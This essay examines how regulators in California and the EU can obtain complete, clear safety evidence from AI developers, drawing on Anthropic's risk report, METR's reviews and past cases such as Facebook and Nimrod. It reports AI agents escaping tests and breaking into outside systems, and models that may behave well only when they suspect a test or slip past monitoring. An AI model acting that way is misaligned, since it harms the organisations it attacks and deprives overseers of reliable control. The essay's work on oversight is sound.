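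Bonta's lawsuit gives developers little reason to expect leniency. Both claims concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, so a company that answered every question in its subpoena might still have faced them. The nuclear regulators' 1987 policy is a better model because it generally spared companies that promptly corrected their own errors. An attorney general could announce that he will seek lower penalties for incidents a developer reports before anyone else does, and full penalties for any it omits from a list he requested. Victims could still claim compensation in either case.

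Penalties based on the number of incidents also fall more heavily on developers that look harder, because they find more incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and it found some of the other cases only by going back through old records. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions to those models (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A developer that reports three incidents may have safer models than OpenAI, or it may have checked very little. When an authority asks for the number of incidents, it should also ask what share of testing the developer monitored and how far back it searched.

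Putting the same questions to several companies would also help. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, and European officials have asked about the incidents too. Detrow and Myrow describe the commission's investigation as industry-wide but warn that such investigations can take years. If every developer had to count incidents by the same definition and state how much of its testing it had monitored, a company that searched thoroughly would be less likely to look worse than one that hadn't searched at all.

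## The European Union's requests for information from AI developers

Ten days before California sued OpenAI, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic detailed questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. The Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer without first asking a judge to order a better one. It probably also started with more information than California, because both companies have promised to send its AI Office a long report on each of their most capable models.

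### What a Model Report contains

Both companies made that promise by signing the Code of Practice (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The Code is voluntary and gives developers one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, calls for a Model Report before a developer puts a model with "systemic risk" on the EU market. The Act uses that term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a model acting outside human control.

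The developer must give "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and state the conditions, as far as it can reasonably foresee them, under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions may be the most useful part of the report for a lay reader. If Boeing had written that its assessment of MCAS would fail if pilots took longer than four seconds to react, an official with no engineering training could have asked how often pilots took longer than that.

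The justification must include a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests, including "under-elicitation", which means failing to bring out everything the model can do. The margin must also allow for the model becoming more capable later and for people getting around its safeguards.

The developer must supply all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings. For each relevant test, it must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and many more if the AI Office asks.

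The Model Report also includes outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows. Developers must explain their choice of outside evaluator or justify not using one. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them, whereas California officials see only the redacted documents that developers publish.

For the invented model that solved 18 tasks out of 100, these rules would bring out most of what the official was missing.

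| What the official didn't know | What the Code asks for | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The score was too imprecise to show that the model was below the 20% limit | A justified safety margin | The developer must explain why two percentage points are enough |
| The model had no tools in the reported test | How the developer brought out the model's abilities | The report should mention the lack of tools |
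| The model scored 31% with tools | All relevant results, compared across test settings | The developer must include the run unless it can argue that it was irrelevant |
| The developer stopped each attempt after ten minutes | How the test worked, and five random samples | The samples might show attempts breaking off halfway |

Five samples show what a test looked like, but they can't confirm the score. If the model solved 18 of 100 tasks, there is a 36% chance that five random samples contain no successes. An official would need 14 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. To check the score, she would need nearly all the samples and someone who can tell a success from a failure.

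The developer must update the report when something materially undermines the report's justification, for example when the model gains new tools. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Each update must list what changed and why. This list is a good protection against outdated documents like Boeing's, which still described an old version of MCAS when the FAA approved the plane.

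### What the Code says about clarity

The Code does not require developers to write the Model Report plainly. Its closest requirement is for "any information relevant to understanding" the results of the risk analysis. The random samples are meant "to facilitate independent interpretation" of the tests. The Code also calls for "information relevant for the AI Office to understand" whether the model changes the wider risks from AI. These provisions cover only what the developer must include, so a developer could satisfy them with 600 pages that only a specialist could follow.

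The Code says the level of detail in a report "should be proportionate to the systemic risks". This suits the experts at the AI Office, who need more evidence about a more dangerous model. But it also means that the longest reports will cover the models for which non-specialists most need a short answer. Smaller companies may give less detail, whatever their models can do, to the extent that their size makes this necessary.

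Developers may also refer to reports they have already sent instead of repeating the information. This saves work, but it could recreate the problem with MCAS, whose description was spread over so many documents that readers couldn't put it together. The Code requires developers to publish a summary of the report when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. An official could start with the summary, although the developer may remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

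The European Commission's procedural rules for AI cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), require a company to present information in a "clear, well-structured and intelligible manner" and limit its length and format. These requirements apply only when the company replies to preliminary findings against it, the last stage before a fine. A developer therefore has a firmer duty to write clearly in its defence than in its safety report, even though the report might have made the case unnecessary.

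Nothing obvious prevents the Commission from extending the same sentence to Model Reports when it next revises the Code. Until then, it could argue that a report confusing enough to give a false picture is misleading. That argument might fail, since American courts have disagreed with one another on this point in cases about buried facts.

### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that "technical compliance dialogues" are the Commission's first tool of choice and that it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Article 91 of the Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before the Commission sends a request for information.

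This conversation can help an authority that doesn't know what to ask. The official with the 18-in-100 report could have an engineer explain how the company runs its tests, learn that some runs use tools, and then send a written request for those runs.

A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for any errors, including those that arise because the lawyers misunderstood its engineers.

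In Bronston's case, the questioner had to notice an evasive answer and ask again. The AI Act moves some of that burden to the developer by making incomplete answers punishable. But whether an answer is complete depends on the question. If the Commission asks for the results of tests without tools, a developer that reports only the 18% score has answered in full.

The scientific panel can help write better questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, its 60 independent experts, most of them academics, advise the AI Office and warn it of systemic risks. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer if the panel can justify needing it for its own work. Samwald, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, are members, so the panel should quickly notice if a Model Report lacks something the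 Code requires.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model's weights and source code, and this access may be as extensive as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would otherwise show the developer what the Commission suspected.

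In choosing experts, the Commission must consider any shared owners, staff and resources, and whether the experts have had a contract with the developer, or any other provider of AI models or systems, in at least the previous 12 months. This protects against evaluators who want to keep a customer happy, but it may rule out some of the few people who already know how to test these models. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission has also been building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it.

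These powers should prevent a repeat of the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos, when EU authorities spent months negotiating for access. A decision under Article 92 sets a deadline and specifies the kind of access required. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests that the developer broke the law.

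Fines are the last step, and the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

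The Commission can impose such a fine for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", for ignoring a request or for refusing access to a model. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. This test is more lenient towards developers than the one in the North Anna case, where the power company was liable for a false statement even if it had taken care, but much stricter than a criminal law that requires proof of intent. The developer may respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

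It is less clear whether the fine for misleading information covers a Model Report that the Commission hasn't formally requested. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as requests, and Article 91 mentions the fines only in connection with requests. The Commission could avoid the question by formally requesting the report, or by asking the developer to confirm in a formal reply that the report is complete.

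### Facebook's answer about matching accounts

The Commission has long had similar powers when it reviews mergers, and it used them against Facebook. In 2014, Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could combine the two services' user data, partly because this might strengthen Facebook's position in online advertising. That depended on whether Facebook could tell which WhatsApp and Facebook accounts belonged to the same person.

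Facebook told the Commission that it would be unable to match the accounts reliably by automated means. It said this in the merger notification form and again in reply to a request for information. The Commission approved the purchase in October 2014.

In August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed its users' phone numbers to be linked with their Facebook identities. The Commission investigated and found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million. Facebook said its errors were not intentional, but the Commission only needed to show negligence. It found that Facebook had been at least negligent, because the company knew that the matching question was relevant to the review and that it had a duty to answer correctly.

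The false answer did not change the outcome of the merger review, because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts and had other reasons for approving the purchase. It fined Facebook anyway because the company had kept it from having all the relevant information. American nuclear regulators had taken the same view of VEPCO's statements about a fault that turned out to be inactive.

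The Commission's question about the accounts is a good model for officials without technical training. An official doesn't need to understand databases to ask whether a company can match two lists of users. Facebook had to give a conclusion about what it could do, and the Commission could later compare that conclusion with what Facebook's staff knew.

The case is less encouraging about detecting misleading information. The Commission learned of the problem when WhatsApp publicly announced the new feature, nearly two years after the approval. An AI developer that leaves out a bad test result may never have a reason to announce it. The Commission fined Facebook almost three years after the company's first statement, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period.

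The fine was about 0.4% of Facebook's 2016 revenue, below the limit of 1% for each violation. The Commission took into account that Facebook had admitted the violations and cooperated. The AI Act's 3% limit would have allowed a fine of roughly $830 million on the same revenue. The Act also lets the Commission fine a model's developer for an incomplete answer to any request for information, whereas the merger rules allow this only if the Commission has demanded the information by a formal decision.

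### The first requests in August

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the Office. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later date probably comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posting about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of the 29th.

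The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty companies about safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), but the note on Mondaq lists all of them under copyright. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright, which fits the Commission's total better. She confirmed in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

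The Commission's safety questions covered security, how developers use outside evaluators, and how they monitor models already on the market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The Commission sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation along with its questions. Virkkunen said models had become so advanced that assessing them was increasingly difficult and required great expertise and enough time. Officials can compare developers' answers with the guidance. If it calls for giving evaluators more time with a model than a developer gave them, an official can see the shortfall without understanding the tests.

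The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, also called them that, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. The title could confuse a developer. According to the note on Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the Office about an AI system, such as a chatbot built on a model, though it may face a fine if it answers incorrectly. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, has no such exception and states that the developer "shall supply the information requested". Virkkunen had told the European Parliament before August that answering would become mandatory, as Pisonero Hernández reported.

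### Incident reports without an overall picture

By then the Commission knew about the most serious incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said, according to The Indian Express. They also voluntarily gave the Commission documents.

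The AI Office considered these documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026). Reports differ on when the Commission formally asked for more information. Euronews linked the incidents to requests the Office had already sent, but the topics Virkkunen mentioned in a speech on 14 October were the three from August. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that she told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on 6 November.

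Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from early December, reports, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission approached the companies about the incidents in October. The most likely sequence is a general request in August, some contact about the incidents in October and a formal list of questions on 6 November. This would fit KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, which reports that each company had received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November.

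In Lisbon, Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. She complained that the reports gave the Commission no overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission now wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

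The Code's rules on incident reports help explain why the Commission lacked an overview. For a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. If the developer doesn't yet know one of these details, it must say so in the report. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

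These reports are much better than California's "short and plain statement", which a developer may update but doesn't have to. But each report describes a serious incident, and the Code doesn't ask for a total. A developer has to mention near misses only if it notices a pattern while monitoring a model on the market and can reasonably connect that pattern to the incident. The AI Office could therefore receive every required report, correctly filed, and still not know even roughly how many times the developer's agents had escaped.

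Asking for a total is the right remedy, but the Commission has to define what the companies should count. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs over the summer and found three incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. These counts can't be used to compare how likely each company's agents were to escape, because Anthropic's three incidents were cases in which models had got into other organisations' systems, while OpenAI's count may include much less serious events.

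Both companies may soon face formal investigations over incidents they disclosed. This would be consistent with the Code, which says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An investigation can establish what went wrong without treating the report as an admission.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. The incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission has any power over them.

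Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports that an unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official believed the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

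Scannell's reading is closer to the words of the exemption, which depends on when the testing takes place and doesn't mention its effects. The exception for real-world tests probably doesn't help the Commission either, because the Act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for the agents to attack Hugging Face. But the Commission has a point about the law's purpose, since legislators presumably exempted testing because they expected it to stay inside the developer's own computers.

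People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from both developing and selling them. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A developer could argue that the duty applies only to what it does to a model after placing it on the market.

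The Code supports the Commission on this point, because its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Act. But the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that they had no duty to the EU to take care during testing.

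The dispute also affects what the Commission may ask. Under Article 91, it can request only the documents a developer is required to have and the information needed to assess compliance with the Act. If the Act doesn't cover testing, a developer could refuse to discuss its tests. The Commission would probably reply that it can't tell whether the exemption applies until it knows what happened.

Neither company is known to have refused to answer on these grounds. Both briefed the Commission early and replied to its questions in November. Neither responded immediately when Bloomberg asked about the planned investigations, so it isn't clear whether they accept the Commission's reading of the law. Anthropic has attributed its three incidents to a mistake at its testing partner, Irregular, which left the models connected to the internet. If the Commission opens a case, it will have to decide how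 much checking a developer must do when another company sets up the test.

The Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. The decision also has a political side, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

The Commission can avoid part of the legal dispute by asking about models already on sale. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss is a reason to update the Model Report, even if it involved only a similar model. KultureGeek reports that the Commission has asked both companies how they changed their risk assessments after the summer. A developer that said it had made no changes would have to explain why agents breaking out of its tests were not relevant to the risks of the models its customers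 were using.

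## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it

The Commission has asked Anthropic how the summer's incidents changed its assessment of its models. Anthropic had already published its assessment as of July in a 186-page risk report, issued in August 2026. It also gave a fuller internal version to the testing nonprofit METR, whose review of the chapter on misalignment appeared on 20 October. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but for a different main reason, and it thought the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was. An official who could not judge the report herself could learn a good deal from those two disagreements.

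### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic issues risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for developing dangerous models. The current version calls for a report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company can change the policy at any time, and he counts the reports among the few commitments in it that matter.

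The August report covers misalignment, the use of AI to speed up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its chapter on misalignment is a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s. The format lets a reader without technical training see which claims support the conclusion and ask about the weakest one.

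Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims.

| Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities (roughly, skill at doing harm unnoticed) | Unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| Severe misalignment across most situations that Anthropic has missed | Very unlikely |
| Harm from severe misalignment in particular situations that Anthropic has missed | Low |
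| Safeguards would prevent or limit a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would do the same for hidden misalignment across most situations | Somewhat likely |
| Anthropic has considered the right dangers | Sufficiently |
| Risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned | Low |

Anthropic is least confident about its safeguards against hidden misalignment that affects most of what a model does. Its safety argument for this danger depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

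Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, which draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes that together they make it "very unlikely".

Whether that follows depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose a reader starts out thinking hidden misalignment is 50% likely, and each of the four arguments cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if she also sees a 10% chance that a single flaw makes all four worthless, her probability is about 6%, five times as high.

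Among its limitations, the report lists a possible flaw of this kind, which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, that could weaken the evidence both from current tests and from earlier models. The report also warns that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic disclosed several things that a company protecting its image might have left out. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has sections on a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour and on agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, for eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the record of what they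 would have caught.

Anthropic later had a model check every message people had sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reported that Anthropic also raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

### Why METR agreed, and what worried it

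Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They based it only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR says Anthropic's comments led to small changes but did not alter the review's conclusions.

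METR's best guess was that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly, but METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. A low rating from methods that might miss a higher risk is weak evidence that the risk is low.

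An official who noticed only that both organisations rated the risk as low would miss their most important disagreement, which is about why it is low. Good alignment training might also make the next, more capable model safe, but limited capability would not, because developers are working to remove the limits. METR had published a summary of its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, four weeks before this review appeared.

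Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should state the conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. METR's reasoning suggests that Anthropic would need to redo its argument whenever a model becomes much better at acting without being noticed. A lay official could ask whether this has happened at every new release.

### The examples that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic removed some examples from its public risk report, but METR could read them in the internal version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers still can't see the examples, but they now know that the examples reflect worse on the monitoring than the published evidence does.

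Redaction for security can easily have this effect even if the developer acts in good faith. Suppose a report describes ten cases in which a model misbehaved, and the developer's monitoring caught six of them. Three of the four missed cases would show an attacker what the monitoring fails to detect, so the developer removes them. The public version describes seven cases, including the six that were caught. Readers will infer a success rate of 86%, although the true rate in the ten cases was 60%.

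The developer has a sound reason for each deletion, but the result is a half-truth. It could fix this, while revealing very little to an attacker, by stating that the monitoring caught six of ten cases and that three of the failures are omitted for security reasons.

A reviewer who has both the redacted and unredacted versions can check for this kind of distortion. METR had drafts of both for its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reading the text that Anthropic planned to withhold and judging the redactions against four criteria. A reviewer can help officials most by saying whether reading the hidden text made it more or less worried.

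### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The chapter on automated research gives a clearer example of a true statement that could mislead. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

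METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The invented developer whose model solved 18 tasks out of 100 did the same when it reported that the score was below its 20% limit. Both statements show which side of a threshold the number is on, but not how close it is to the threshold or how uncertain it is.

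METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An official relying on the public sentence would have had no reason to suspect this.

METR had also objected to the corresponding chapter of the previous report, in which Anthropic argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review in May and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review. A reviewer can thus improve the report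 itself, which helps officials who never read the review.

METR's published evidence has gaps too. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a separate study, which METR published in November. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tests very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Readers outside Anthropic and METR therefore have little means of checking the conclusion, although it comes from a credible source.

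### The terms announced on 15 October

Five days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for future reviews. Anthropic wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

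Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can still require redactions, though only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms followed hard negotiations, and Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

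OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The terms for one of the four, Apollo Research, are public enough to compare with METR's.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | What the company can remove | What the reviewer can say about removals |
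|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, 20 October | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review | METR stated that Anthropic had removed nothing |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, 5 November | The private report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR under the terms of 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Information in narrowly defined categories | Whether it disagrees with a redaction |
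| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |

The November review appeared after the announcement, but Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from it, probably because METR had begun work in August under an earlier agreement. It will take another review or two to see how narrow the new categories are in practice.

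Apollo can also publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI when a researcher misunderstands an engineer, but it also means that an employee's warning might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

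Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. An official who reads that "independent experts" reviewed a report should ask whether those experts could have published an unfavorable verdict.

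Outside access has already improved one of Anthropic's disclosures. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company's staff noticed that the search behind its three reported break-ins had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Preparing the files for an outsider was enough to expose the mistake, without a probing question from METR.

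### The Nimrod safety case

A reviewer can also have access and fail to use it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a couple of years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

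BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. In late summer 2004, it presented the results to its customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and gave the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell the meeting how many hazards remained open. The ministry's staff could have learned this from the company's reports, but they did not read them carefully.

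The ministry had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, to catch this kind of problem. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the meeting, and later that year signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports. The sign-off may have done more harm than having no adviser, since it gave the ministry a reason to stop looking for problems.

QinetiQ was working for the customer, so the usual worry that reviewers go easy on the company paying them doesn't explain what happened. Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed that saw the safety case as paperwork. But engineers had modified the plane over those years, including by adding equipment for mid-air refuelling, so its early record was weaker evidence about the plane that crashed.

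Anthropic's argument from its experience with earlier models has a similar weakness, because each new model differs from the last in ways that nobody fully understands. Anthropic does acknowledge in the report that abilities might change suddenly. METR did much better than QinetiQ because it read the internal report and published its objections. It also stated at the top of its review what it had read and who could have censored the review. An official can check such a statement without technical training, and could refuse to rely on any review that lacks one.

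The Nimrod's open hazards were in the reports, so a reviewer could have found them just by reading. But to find a test run that a developer's report leaves out, a reviewer needs access to the developer's records. METR didn't use those records for its October review, but should have access to them under the new terms.

Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written with the people who operate the aircraft. Anthropic's 186-page report is far from meeting that standard. Anthropic could begin each chapter with the number of claims it considers unproven. BAE Systems withheld the equivalent figure from its customer.

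### Is METR independent enough?

METR's technical skill is its easiest qualification to establish. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI in the autumn. So when METR doubts a developer's monitoring, it does so with some practical experience of how such monitoring fails.

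METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to the same page. A reviewer with that much money doesn't need fees from any one developer to survive. Donors can have interests too, so a regulator relying on METR would want to know who they are. In earlier years, AI companies also gave METR free computing credits for its research.

Dependence on access is harder to remove. METR can study a company's internal systems only while the company allows it, and a nonprofit that exists to study the most advanced models has a lot to lose if a developer denies it access. Rif Saurous of METR described this "soft pressure" to California senators. Mother Jones contrasts the arrangement with bank examination, which has far stricter standards of independence.

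METR's published record suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far. In 2026 it found one of Anthropic's chapters inadequately supported, called another far from adequate, and suggested more informative wording for a third. But outsiders can't see what it might have toned down. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI could also count against it under the EU's rule on experts' recent contracts.

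Few people can do this work, and many of them know each other. Mother Jones notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. Nothing suggests that this has influenced METR's work on OpenAI. Financial regulators have rules for declaring such ties, and AI reviewers will need similar rules.

A second reviewer could provide a partial check. If two groups separately reviewed the same evidence and reached different conclusions, an official would learn that the evidence was weak without having to understand it. OpenAI's four assessors won't provide this check, because each is reviewing a different subject.

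### Security, trade secrets and who may read the evidence

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because malicious people could use it and because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The security argument is stronger for details of how a safeguard failed than for a count of the failures, because the count would be of almost no use to an attacker.

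Sharing secrets with reviewers creates security risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Reviewers will become more attractive targets as they gain employee-level access. A poorly protected government office that collected unredacted reports from every developer would be an even more attractive target.

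Trade secrecy is a more awkward reason because the most valuable facts about a model can also be the ones that determine its risk. One example is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Competitors would like to know how the company achieves the speedup, and the public needs to know how fast dangerous abilities may arrive. McCandlish's concern about competitors is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

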